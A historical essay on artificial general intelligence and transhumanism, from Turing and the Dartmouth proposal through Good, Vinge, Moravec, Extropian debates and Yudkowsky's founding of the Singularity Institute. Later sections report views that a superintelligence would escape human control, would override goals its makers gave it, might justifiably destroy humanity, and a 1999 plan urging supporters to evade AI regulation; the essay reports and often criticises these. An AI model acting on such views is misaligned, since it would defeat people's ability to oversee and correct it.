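# Artificial general intelligence as a transhumanist ambition, a laboratory goal and a disputed possibility

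## What artificial general intelligence and transhumanism mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do most or all of the intellectual tasks that people can do. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one kind of task, such as playing chess. A superintelligence would far exceed the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has settled how much a machine must be able to do to count as AGI. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI by the ability to do most economically valuable work, while researchers at Google DeepMind grade systems by level of performance. The term dates from 1997, but computer scientists had pursued the same goal under other names for almost half a century before that.

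Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond human limits of lifespan, mind and body. The biologist Julian Huxley popularized the word. In *Transhumanism* (1957), he proposed it as a name for the belief that the human species can transcend itself as a whole, not just through occasional exceptional individuals, and described this as "man remaining man, but transcending himself". Huxley thought that once enough people could say they believed in transhumanism, humanity would be on the threshold of an existence as different from ours as ours is from Peking man's.

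An organised movement took another thirty years to form. In the 1960s the futurist F. M. Esfandiary, who later took the name FM-2030, taught in New York that people who adopted new technologies and ways of life were "transhuman", on their way to becoming something else. Self-described transhumanists began to meet in Los Angeles in the early 1980s. In 1988 Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy*, a magazine whose libertarian-leaning circle became the Extropians. In 1992 they founded the Extropy Institute, whose mailing list introduced many early internet users to these ideas. By then the meaning of transhumanism had shifted, as More looked forward to a posthuman condition, while Huxley had expected man to remain man.

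A person can want a thinking machine without wanting to live forever, and vice versa. Transhumanists came to want both, but they adopted the goal of building a thinking machine from computer science, where it had been the founding ambition.

### The founding ambition of computer science

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's place, and the new question is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. Turing expected that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying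 it correctly after five minutes.

This confidence rested on a mathematical property of digital computers. Given enough storage and speed, one computer can mimic any machine that moves between discrete states, so a thinking machine would require the right program rather than a special design. Turing granted that the nervous system is not a discrete-state machine, but argued that a digital computer could still give the right sort of answers with the right frequencies, so the interrogator could not exploit the difference.

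The hard part was finding the program. Turing could write about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that sixty people working at that rate for fifty years might finish the job if they threw nothing away. As a shortcut, he proposed a "child machine", a simple program that would start out something like a blank notebook and acquire an adult mind through education. The experimenter would try one such machine, see how well it learned, change it and try again. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement replacing natural selection. The experimenter would teach the machine partly through rewards and punishments and partly through instructions in some language, often with little idea of what was happening inside it. Turing had already built a version and taught it a few things, but his methods were too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

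Turing's "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" closes with the hope that machines will eventually "compete with men in all purely intellectual fields", which describes AGI without using the term. Turing answered nine objections at length but admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views.

Five years later, four researchers turned the same hope into a research project and named it artificial intelligence. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed a two-month study by ten men at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. John McCarthy taught mathematics there, Marvin Minsky was a junior fellow at Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester worked at IBM, and Claude Shannon, who had founded information theory, worked at Bell Laboratories. They conjectured that every feature of intelligence can in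 principle be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it. Their seven topics included language, "neuron nets", abstraction, creativity and self-improvement, which they thought a truly intelligent machine would probably carry out. Like Turing, they saw programming as the main obstacle, ahead of limited computing power. They expected a significant advance on at least one of the seven topics in a single summer.

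The roboticist Rodney Brooks pointed out in a 2018 essay that the Dartmouth proposal neither describes human intelligence nor argues that machines can have it. He also said that general intelligence "has always been the goal" of AI researchers, including those whose results looked narrow. They spent years on toy worlds of wooden blocks because their equipment could handle nothing more complex. This is one insider's account of what thousands of colleagues wanted, but the dates support it for the field's founders, since the Dartmouth proposal was written two years before Huxley's essay and 33 years before *Extropy*.

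Confident forecasts followed. In the most quoted, Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Writers often date the sentence to 1965. Muehlhauser (2016), who checked the original texts in a study for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder of research on AI risk, dates it to 1960, which puts the deadline at 1980. Muehlhauser also doubts that Simon meant human-level machines, because Simon goes on to describe where people would keep an advantage. The economist Richard Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, noted that Simon listed in the same 1960 work what people still did best, which was solving problems flexibly, using their senses and hands, and walking over rough ground.

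Simon's qualification is more about employment than about what machines would be able to do, so it weakens the forecast less than it seems to. He was applying the doctrine of comparative advantage, under which a job goes to whoever gives up the least other work to do it. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary still leaves the typing to the secretary, and people could likewise remain in work even if machines were able to do everything.

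Minsky was equally bold in the 1967 book *Computation*, which Muehlhauser quotes. He was convinced that within a generation few "compartments of intellect" would remain outside the machine's realm. In 1970, *Life* magazine attributed a still bolder forecast to him, that a machine would have average human intelligence in three to eight years. That forecast should carry little weight, because Minsky denied having said it and another researcher the journalist had interviewed complained of imaginary quotations.

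The optimists did not persuade everyone. At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy told John Pierce, executive director of research at Bell Laboratories, that Pierce's picture of computing was static. Minsky offered bets on how well machines would one day read. Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

### How the aim lost its standing

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the early AI programs in a 1965 RAND Corporation report, "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", which he expanded into the 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. He argued that people rely on an unspoken sense of what matters in a situation, and that programs following explicit rules lacked this sense. He therefore didn't see success at games and puzzles as a first step towards general intelligence. AI researchers hardly responded, and often misdescribed his argument when they did. Muehlhauser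 expected to side with the researchers when he began reading the 1965 report, but he judged it largely correct, for roughly the right reasons.

Muehlhauser also noticed that Dreyfus often wrote that a "digital computer" could not do something when he meant a computer running the kind of program people wrote in the 1960s. Read that way, Dreyfus had a strong case against hand-written rules but a much weaker one against a machine that learns. Turing had already answered a related argument. He agreed that nobody can write rules of conduct for every circumstance, such as a traffic light that shows red and green at once. But he argued that people could still be machines, since their behaviour may obey laws of nature that nobody has written down.

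Funding cuts hurt AI research more than philosophical criticism did. In 1966 an American advisory committee found that machines could not translate general scientific text and had no immediate prospect of doing so, and the US government cancelled its translation projects. Funding for neural networks dwindled after 1969, when Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits on what simple ones could do. The Pentagon's research agency cut its AI spending around 1973.

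In Britain the Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, wanted an outsider's opinion of artificial intelligence research and asked the applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill, who spent two months on it. The *Lighthill Report* (1973) divided the field into advanced automation, computer models of the nervous system, and a bridge between the two that consisted mostly of building robots. Lighthill found some respectable results in the first two but concluded that the bridge, on which the idea of a single science of intelligence depended, had failed.

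Lighthill singled out one general cause, the combinatorial explosion. When a program reasons by trying out combinations of the facts it knows, the number of combinations grows far faster than the number of facts. Ten facts form about a thousand groups, and a hundred form more than 10³⁰. Faster computers help very little. Programs avoided the problem only where people had supplied detailed knowledge of one domain, as in a program that inferred the structure of molecules from mass-spectrometer readings. Chess programs had reached the level of an English county club player, which Lighthill credited mostly to the human experience behind their scoring of positions. Respected scientists had written to Lighthill in 1972 about the possibility of an all-purpose machine intelligence in the 1980s and one beyond the human level by 2000, but the general-purpose program seemed to him "as remote as ever".

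Researchers in the field protested. McCarthy remarked in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with AI and referred to no specific papers. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex whose reply the council printed alongside the report, objected that the "bridge" was really basic research with its own purpose, which was to find the mechanisms that can produce intelligent behaviour. His objection to Lighthill's scheme is fair, but the research did not produce a general program, and the British academic establishment lost confidence in AI for almost a decade.

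Funding returned in the 1980s, but for expert systems, programs that applied a specialist's knowledge to one narrow job. One that configured orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation saved the company an estimated $40 million a year. Senior researchers were uneasy, and at a 1984 panel Drew McDermott warned of an "AI winter" if expectations ran too high again. By the end of the decade, confidence had collapsed. In the 1990s many researchers avoided the phrase "human level" for fear of looking like dreamers, and the field regained respectability by working on well-defined problems such as speech recognition.

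In the 1990s, futurists took over the forecasting of human-level AI. In a collection of 65 published predictions, Muehlhauser found only three from between 1971 and 1992, and then 18 from a close-knit group of 1990s futurists who met on mailing lists such as the Extropians' or corresponded with those who did. The sample probably exaggerates their share, because the people who assembled it were contractors for an institute that one of these futurists had co-founded. That bias does not easily explain the gap after 1971, however. Transhumanists were openly discussing general machine intelligence when most computer scientists preferred not to.

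### Possible, reachable, and by when

Someone who calls AGI feasible may mean that it is possible in principle, that researchers can reach it by current methods, or that it will arrive by a given date. Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for another. The machine Simon predicted did not exist by 1980, which showed that his date was wrong but did not show whether such a machine could exist.

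Shannon, who had put his name to the Dartmouth conjecture, accepted the first claim on a condition, doubted the second and offered no date. At the 1961 panel, in remarks that Muehlhauser reproduces, Shannon said that if the brain is a machine, then a computer with enough memory can in principle imitate it exactly. But the imitation might run very slowly, and somebody would first have to describe the brain in full detail, which nobody could do. Shannon saw little resemblance between the brain and the computers of the day. Their wiring was exact, while the brain's looked partly random, and one bad connection could upset them. They also took one small step at a time, while much of the brain is active at once. Pattern recognition and translation might therefore need a different type of computer, with each function spread over many components, and such a machine could be very hard for people to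 invent. Two years later Shannon wrote that machines cleverer than people were a long way off, "if we ever have to cross" that bridge.

A verdict on current methods also goes out of date when the methods change. Shannon was judging the computers of 1961, and Dreyfus the programs of 1965. Lighthill declined to speculate about anything after 2000. Brooks told journalists in 2018 that AGI "isn't coming any time soon", though he agreed with a reader that the long-term trajectory would lead to it. He was judging the AI of 2018, before large language models, which are networks that learn to predict text, had become the basis of the leading systems.

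By then, building AGI was the stated purpose of well-funded companies, and some of the people who founded, financed or inspired them had come from transhumanist circles. What did these companies take from transhumanism, and how sound is the goal they share with it?

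## Superhuman machines in transhumanist writing, 1965 to 2005

Turing and the Dartmouth group hoped for a machine that could match people, but transhumanists wrote mostly about machines that would far surpass them. Transhumanists took this idea from the British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War. Good published it in the 1960s, before there was an organised transhumanist movement.

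### Good's intelligence explosion

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of those years were in human form. Good therefore expected that anyone who could build the lizard could build the baby for many times the money, and a baby Newton for a small percentage more. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was constructed and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. He expected science to develop explosively from there, and guessed 1978 as the date.

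Three years later Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument the form that later writers quote. It has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
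4. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one in the twentieth century.

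The argument also depends on someone building the first machine, and Good's case for doing so was economic. The computing expert B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to construct human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine with only ordinary intellectual abilities would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that if engineers could build one, they could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the cost.

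Step 3 follows from Good's definition, because a machine that beats everyone at every kind of intellectual work also beats them at designing machines. Step 4 needs defending, because it assumes that the ability to design machines keeps growing with intelligence in each generation, which the definition does not guarantee. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) described how this might fail. If a 10 per cent gain in intelligence allows the next generation to gain only 5 per cent, the one after that 2.5 per cent, and so on, the descendants of a machine that starts at 100 on some scale of intelligence will pass 121 but never reach 122. If every generation instead gains 10 per cent, fifty generations multiply the starting level more than a hundredfold.

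In a note to the 1962 essay, Good wondered whether a brain with too many neurons might be impossible to organise, much as a business or a country can grow too large. He preferred the explanation that people are not cleverer because a bigger head would make them top-heavy. If machine intelligence did have a ceiling, he reasoned, the hope of an explosion would rest on specially bred men and women, but he thought such a ceiling unlikely.

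In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, who had been at Dartmouth in 1956, published a related argument that requires machines to become faster but not more intelligent. It assumes that engineers take two years to double the speed of computers, and that machines of human ability then take over the engineering. After two years these machines run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes them one year, the next six months, and so on. The total, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, is four years. As Chalmers noted, physics would stop this before speeds became infinite. The sum also leaves out the time a fast designer spends waiting for a factory or an experiment, an omission that critics inside the transhumanist movement later emphasized.

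### Vinge's deadline

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and computer scientist who also wrote science fiction, gave the idea its popular name in a 1983 opinion article and presented a fuller version at a NASA-sponsored symposium ten years later. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

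Vinge described four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, or large networks of them might. The link between people and computers might grow so close that the users counted as superhuman. Biologists might also improve the human brain directly. The first three routes depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge based his thirty-year forecast mostly on how steadily hardware had been improving.

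He expected the change to be fast by analogy with evolution. Humans progress far faster than evolution does because they can try things out in their heads, whereas natural selection works only through living creatures. A mind that could run such simulations much faster would speed things up again. The analogy is suggestive, but it compares only two cases, and people still have to build most of what they imagine.

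The word "singularity" caused confusion from the start. Mathematicians use it for a point where a quantity becomes infinite or a formula stops working. Vinge later explained that he meant a point where familiar models of the future break down and something more complicated has to replace them, not that anything becomes infinite. He was more pessimistic than Good about whether a superhuman machine would be docile, and thought it would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits.

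### Moravec's arithmetic

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, tried to calculate how much hardware a human-level machine would need in a paper that opened the first issue of the *Journal of Transhumanism* in March 1998. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) announced it on the Extropians' mailing list.

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understood it unusually well, and robot-vision programs did a similar job, so he could compare the two. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, roughly ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes

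1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina. If the rest of the brain does as much computing per unit of volume, matching all of it takes

10⁹ × 100,000 = 10¹⁴ instructions per second,

or 100 million MIPS.

Moravec tested his figure for the brain against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked through chess positions at a rate equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of that figure. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support, because nobody had measured the fraction Kasparov used and Moravec had no reason to choose a thirtieth except that it fitted.

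Moravec based his date on the price of hardware. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of the target, but he saw no reason why anyone would tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine to do what "millions of inexpensive original-model humans" could do. Human-level machines would make economic sense when the hardware cost about $1,000. Personal computers in 1998 ran at a little over 100 MIPS, so they had to become a million times faster, which takes twenty doublings. That would take until the late 2010s with a doubling every year, the pace Moravec saw in the late 1990s, or until about 2027 with one every eighteen months. He predicted that home computers would have the hardware "before 2030".

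Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ was about a hundred times his figure from the 1970s, because he had changed his method twice. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that he had arrived at about 10¹² in the 1970s by counting switching operations in the brain. In the mid-1980s he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10¹³. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and this raised the estimate to 10¹⁴.

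Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist who commented on the 1998 paper, doubted that the retina was a good guide to other neural tissue, because it is flat, highly optimised and repetitive, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. He counted signals between groups of cortical neurons and got 10¹⁶. Moravec defended his use of volume with an evolutionary argument. Two small neurons use about as much of the body's resources as one twice the size, he argued, so evolution should have maximised the computing done per unit of volume, whatever the number of cells. He granted that the retina might be better or worse than average.

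A 10,000-fold difference between estimates matters less here than it normally would in setting a date, because a tenfold error in the target takes only three or four extra doublings to make up, or three to five years. A much greater risk to the forecast was that the doublings would stop, or that hardware was not the main thing missing.

### The missing program

Transhumanists raised the second possibility themselves. On the Extropians' list, in reply to someone who expected human-level AI within twenty years, Tale'sedrin (1998) wrote that however often the computing power available at a given price doubled, "that doubling produces no software". Alexander Chislenko, another regular, similarly argued that if programmers can imitate a small insect today and computers become a million times more powerful, "all we'll get is a lot of very fast insects".

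The economist Robin Hanson (1998) put the objection more sharply in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*. Moravec had shown that progress kept pace with computing power in chess, vision, speech and handwriting. But many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they required so much computing power, and had chosen fields where they thought the shortage was of knowledge, meaning facts that somebody would have to enter into the program. Moravec's evidence does not show that faster computers would help there. Włodzisław Duch, a Polish computer scientist, added that an earlier AI project, the "fifth generation", had also advertised its machines' speed in logical inferences per second, and little had come of it.

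Moravec first answered that from 1960 to 1990 the computers used by ordinary AI programs had stayed at about 1 MIPS, because budgets shrank as fast as computers improved. In those years robots could not reliably cross a room. Computing power then began to double yearly, and by 1998 robots were driving cross-country. Moravec's thesis adviser, John McCarthy, held that existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed a few theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Moravec thought this was a giant mistake, because most human intelligence is unconscious and takes enormous amounts of computation.

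He also argued that engineers could develop the program by retracing evolution, which had produced intelligence by trial and error in what he put at no more than 10¹⁸ survival experiments, failures included. They could work in small useful steps and occasionally borrow a solution from biology. Larger computers did supply part of the program, because they could learn. The first successful programs for reading print used rules that people had written for the shapes of letters, while later programs, running on faster machines, learned the shapes from examples.

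Moravec claimed that computing power set the pace of progress in AI under the conditions of the 1990s. Hanson asked whether he would then dismiss 99 per cent of AI researchers and spend the money on supercomputers for the rest. Moravec calculated that 1,000 researchers on ordinary workstations would have human-level hardware in year 20. Ten researchers on supercomputers would have it in year 14, but they could not do enough trial and error in that time. He therefore accepted that finding the program was a separate job that needed many people.

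By October 2005 IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, more than Moravec's estimate for the brain, but no human-level program existed to run on it. This shows that hardware alone is not enough, though Moravec had not thought it was. In 2010 Chalmers still considered software the biggest bottleneck and said that nobody had come close to the right algorithms. The large language models that followed lend more support to Moravec's view, because they acquired their abilities by learning from huge amounts of text on very large computers, without anyone writing those abilities in by hand.

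*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998) was the fullest transhumanist treatment of the software problem. Bostrom took Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations per second as the minimum a human-level machine would need. For the maximum, he multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal to get about 10¹⁷. He expected supercomputers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024.

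Bostrom proposed that the program copy the way the brain learns. This would be hopeless if each human ability depended on its own inborn wiring, but he cited evidence that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is more flexible than that. Experimenters had rerouted visual signals into the hearing region of newborn ferrets' brains, and it became sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. If a few general learning rules account for most of what the cortex does, a programmer needs those rules, a suitable starting structure and plenty of sensory input. Bostrom thought neuroscientists might know enough by about 2012, which he called a wild guess.

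Bostrom judged that backpropagation, the standard method for training artificial neural networks, worked for networks of a few thousand neurons but scaled badly beyond that. The method adjusts each connection according to how much it contributed to an error. Bostrom was right to expect more from general learning than from hand-entered knowledge, but he underestimated backpropagation. Engineers now use it to train large language models, and they did not have to wait for neuroscience to supply a method that scaled.

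"How Long Before Superintelligence?" (1998) outlines the case for believing that superhuman AI will arrive "within the first third of the next century". In a 2008 postscript, Bostrom clarified that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately and that he thought superintelligence by 2033 was less than 50 per cent likely.

### What the machine was for

In 1998 Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association for transhumanists of all political views. That year an international group drafted the Transhumanist Declaration, which foresees redesigning the human condition and includes machine intelligence as one part of that change. Its examples begin with the inevitability of ageing, followed by the limits of human and artificial intellects, unchosen psychology, suffering and confinement to the Earth.

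Superhuman machines were unusually useful among transhumanist ambitions because they might deliver the others. Good had already imagined medicine making giant strides every month once machines took over the hardest problems. He also imagined eventual overpopulation after disease ended and unemployment caused by cheap robots. The benefits Bostrom listed included better drugs and relief from boring and dangerous work. Such benefits also gave people a personal interest in when the machines would arrive. The Australian writer Damien Broderick, whose 1997 book *The Spike* was about the singularity, thought that many people then alive might see it, and that their lives could be far longer than they expected.

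The American inventor Ray Kurzweil hoped to merge with the machines. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. He set the singularity at 2045, when the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. He expected people to keep up because microscopic robots in the bloodstream would connect their brains to computers, where most of their thinking would gradually move. His date for human-level AI depended on how soon engineers could imitate a whole human brain, and Chalmers had the impression that most neuroscientists found such estimates too optimistic.

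Moravec expected machines to succeed us. He pictured human abilities as a landscape, with arithmetic and rote memory in the lowlands, chess and theorem-proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social skill on the peaks. He compared computers to rising water that had flooded the lowlands and would cover the peaks within another half century, and he proposed building arks. One reader wrote to the journal asking how to board them and where to find the best information on "virtual immortality".

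Marvin Minsky, one of the four men behind the Dartmouth proposal, took a similar view in *Scientific American* in 1994. He asked whether robots would inherit the Earth and answered yes, "but they will be our children". He also looked forward to replacing worn-out parts of the brain, so these children might include altered versions of ourselves. Minsky and Moravec were established AI researchers, and transhumanists could quote them without exaggerating their views.

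Bostrom also saw a danger. He wrote in 1998 that people might come to regard superintelligence as a threat to the survival of the human species, and that it was disputed whether programmers could guarantee its obedience or even its harmlessness. He expected development to continue regardless, driven by profit, curiosity and ideology, and by people who did not mind if machines gradually displaced biological humans. In a comment he wrote the same year, he warned against assuming that a very intelligent machine would choose a worthy goal. He thought a machine could plausibly have the sole purpose of turning the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible, except that it was hard to see why anybody would build it. He allowed, however, that a serious mistake could give a machine values its makers never intended.

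### A surge, or uploads first

Hanson set up a debate about Vinge's concept of the singularity because he thought conversations about it wandered too much to test the idea. He invited 34 people to comment and thirteen did, as he reported in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998). Vinge replied to them, and in September the discussion moved to the Extropians' mailing list for two weeks of open argument. Good, Minsky and Moravec were invited but did not comment.

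Most people who had heard the idea from Vinge over the years doubted that a machine could ever equal a human being. Vinge noticed that this group hardly raised that doubt. They mainly argued about what would happen next.

Max More, the co-founder of *Extropy*, was sure that human-level AI would come eventually, but he doubted that anything much smarter would follow quickly. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He pointed out that the world already had plenty of human-level intelligence, and its cognitive scientists had not managed to raise their own intelligence to a higher level. Machines that merely thought faster would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. Even a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of slower people and organisations. Businesses, for example, had used computers for decades before the gains in productivity became visible. He thought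 better intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

Hanson challenged the step that Good had left undefended. He argued that people tend to make the easiest improvements first, so the task gets harder as they get better at it. Average IQ scores had risen greatly over the twentieth century without accelerating. Computers had made chip designers far more productive for decades, but chips were not improving any faster, because the design work had also become harder. He also made an economic objection: a cheaper way of thinking lowers some costs once, which gives the economy a single boost but does not by itself make it grow faster permanently. In a separate paper that June, *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) concluded from historical trends that the world economy might switch to much faster growth in about 150 years. A technology could bring that switch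 forward only if it greatly raised the return on investment.

These examples are evidence against a smooth, automatic intelligence explosion. They are weaker evidence against one driven by machines that do all the research themselves, because the people involved in all of Hanson's cases changed little, and nobody in 1998 had data on such machines.

Vinge still thought a very fast transition likely, but he conceded that a slow one would be much safer and said he hoped for it. He also imagined how analysts in 2050 might explain why no singularity had happened. He suggested that the effectiveness of software might grow only with the logarithm of hardware power, so that each tenfold improvement in computers would add the same small gain, and large software projects would keep failing because of their complexity. He would bet on this outcome if engineers went on specifying everything in advance.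 If they turned to less predictable, more biological methods for their largest systems, he thought the singularity was probably coming, and that within ten or fifteen years people might best describe the most powerful systems as animals. Neural networks that engineers train on examples, and whose behaviour they cannot fully predict, are much closer to these biological methods.

Vinge also retreated from the claim that nobody can know anything about the world after the singularity. Sandberg had complained that this claim ended discussion the way "It is the Will of God" does among believers. In a summary that Hanson (1998) forwarded to the list in a post headed *Singularity*, Vinge said only that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past.

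Many transhumanists did not expect AI to be the first superintelligence. Max More thought superintelligence would most likely come from joining people more closely to their machines. Others looked to mind uploading, which means copying a person's mind into a computer by simulating the brain in detail. Hanson published "If Uploads Come First" in *Extropy* in 1994. Uploading was attractive because it seemed to avoid the need to write a program for intelligence. Engineers would have to scan a brain and model its small parts accurately, but they would not have to understand how the parts produce intelligence. Bostrom guessed that if programming a mind proved very hard, the first superintelligences might be uploaded people running at high speed, provided molecular machines had made the scanning possible. Seven years later, his "A History of Transhumanist Thought" reported that transhumanists still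 disagreed over whether AI would bring any sudden change.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, still a teenager, was the most enthusiastic of the thirteen. He argued that the singularity would be good and was close to inevitable. Vinge wrote that he wanted to say "Yes, yes!" and that this made him suspicious, because many of the most successful ideologies had promised their followers that what they hoped for was bound to happen, whether or not it was true.

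## How the Singularity Institute went from hastening AGI to warning against it

Yudkowsky had committed himself to the singularity two years before Hanson's debate. He grew up with a copy of *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition* and dreamed of uploading his mind, building a planet and exploring the galaxy. In 1996 he came across the idea of the singularity in a library book by Vinge. He recalled in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (Yudkowsky 1998) that he thought first that Vinge was right, and then that he knew how he would spend the rest of his life.

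In November 1996, Eliezer Yudkowsky, aged 17, told the Extropians' mailing list about his online essay "Staring Into The Singularity". His post, headed *Sites* (Yudkowsky 1996), gives the essay's interim answer to the meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" Four years later he co-founded the Singularity Institute to pursue that goal. In 2025 he and the institute's president published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book warning against building superhuman AI.

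### Why a smarter mind was supposed to be a better one

Yudkowsky at first assumed that any superintelligence would be good. In *My Childhood Death Spiral* (Yudkowsky 2008), one of several essays about his early mistakes, he traced this assumption to his childhood, when adults told him that wisdom mattered more than intelligence and he decided that they did not understand intelligence. He reasoned that working out what is right takes thought, and that nobody can explain an ethical dilemma to a chimpanzee, so superintelligence "would necessarily imply supermorality".

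In December 1996 a member of the Extropians' list accused Yudkowsky of worshipping the singularity, and he answered with an argument in *Re: Singularity-worship* (Yudkowsky 1996). He wrote that most goals serve other goals. For example, a person crosses a room to get a tissue, and wants the tissue to stop an itch. A mind that questions its goals can drop a pointless one, such as crossing the room when there is a tissue within reach. He argued that a mind far beyond ours would question all its goals, including those its makers had given it, and look for one that justified itself. Such a goal would hold for every mind, so he concluded that the machine would be ethical. He noted that this depended on whether the new goal could override the built-in ones, but he was confident it would turn out that way. He also warned against giving machines fixed rules like Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, because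 they might backfire.

By 1997 he had a second argument, which he reconstructed from memory in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (Yudkowsky 2008). Suppose there is a probability p that something really matters, and let D be how much better it would then be to build a superintelligence than not to build one. If nothing matters, the two choices are equally good. The expected advantage of building is therefore

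p × D + (1 − p) × 0 = pD.

Yudkowsky argued that people could ignore the possibility that nothing matters when deciding what to do, and should act as if something does. Philosophers had failed for 2,500 years to find out what matters, but he thought a superintelligence might succeed. If someone objected that the machine might wipe out humanity, he replied that either this would be the right thing to do or nothing was right or wrong, in which case the objection had no force.

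The reply leaves out a third possibility, that the machine wipes out humanity and is wrong to do so. Yudkowsky overlooked it because he assumed that any mind that worked out what it should do would be compelled to do it. The calculation cannot make up for this omission, because it does not determine whether D is positive, which the objector doubted.

Yudkowsky accepted that superintelligence was dangerous long before he gave up trying to hasten it. In September 1998 he was still sure that superintelligences would be ethical, but no longer sure that this would stop them from taking people apart for spare atoms. He asked whether it would be so horrible if humanity died "giving birth to something greater". He wrote that his dedication to the singularity hardly depended on whether the chance of such outcomes was 0 or 90 per cent. He took this view because he still believed that if the machines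 killed everyone, they would have a good reason.

### An institute to build it

On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky posted a detailed programme, *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999), to the Extropians' list and two others. He proposed to set off Good's intelligence explosion with a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person but be able to redesign itself. He wanted the AI to arrive before weapons made with nanotechnology, which builds things atom by atom, became capable of destroying humanity, as he expected they would. He therefore set a target date of 2010, and preferably 2005, though he did not think these the most likely dates.

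Volunteers would write the core of the program as open-source software, and companies would develop it further because it could cut the cost of software by helping their programmers find bugs. A non-profit institute would start with one or two developers and raise most of its money from Silicon Valley millionaires. Its supporters should also be ready to oppose any attempt to regulate AI, "or evade those regulations if they are successful".

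Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000. It soon dropped the open-source plan because he now thought a small private team could build the seed AI. When the institute gained tax-exempt status in April 2001, the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, published his notice, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*. In it, he announced that the institute's long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity" by building and teaching the first superhuman AI.

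### Intelligence without good intentions

The same notice mentions "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's name for a machine with benevolent goals. He had begun working on it as a contingency plan, in case there was no objective morality for a superintelligence to discover. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) described the design features that would make an AI benevolent and analysed how its psychology was likely to differ from a human's. The book treated the machine's goodness as an engineering problem, although Yudkowsky had not yet given up his old belief that goodness would come automatically with intelligence. In *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky 2000), which he revised that April, he still called it "probably true" that a superintelligence would be super-ethical. He marked as "unknown" whether people would recognise its ethics as kindness and love.

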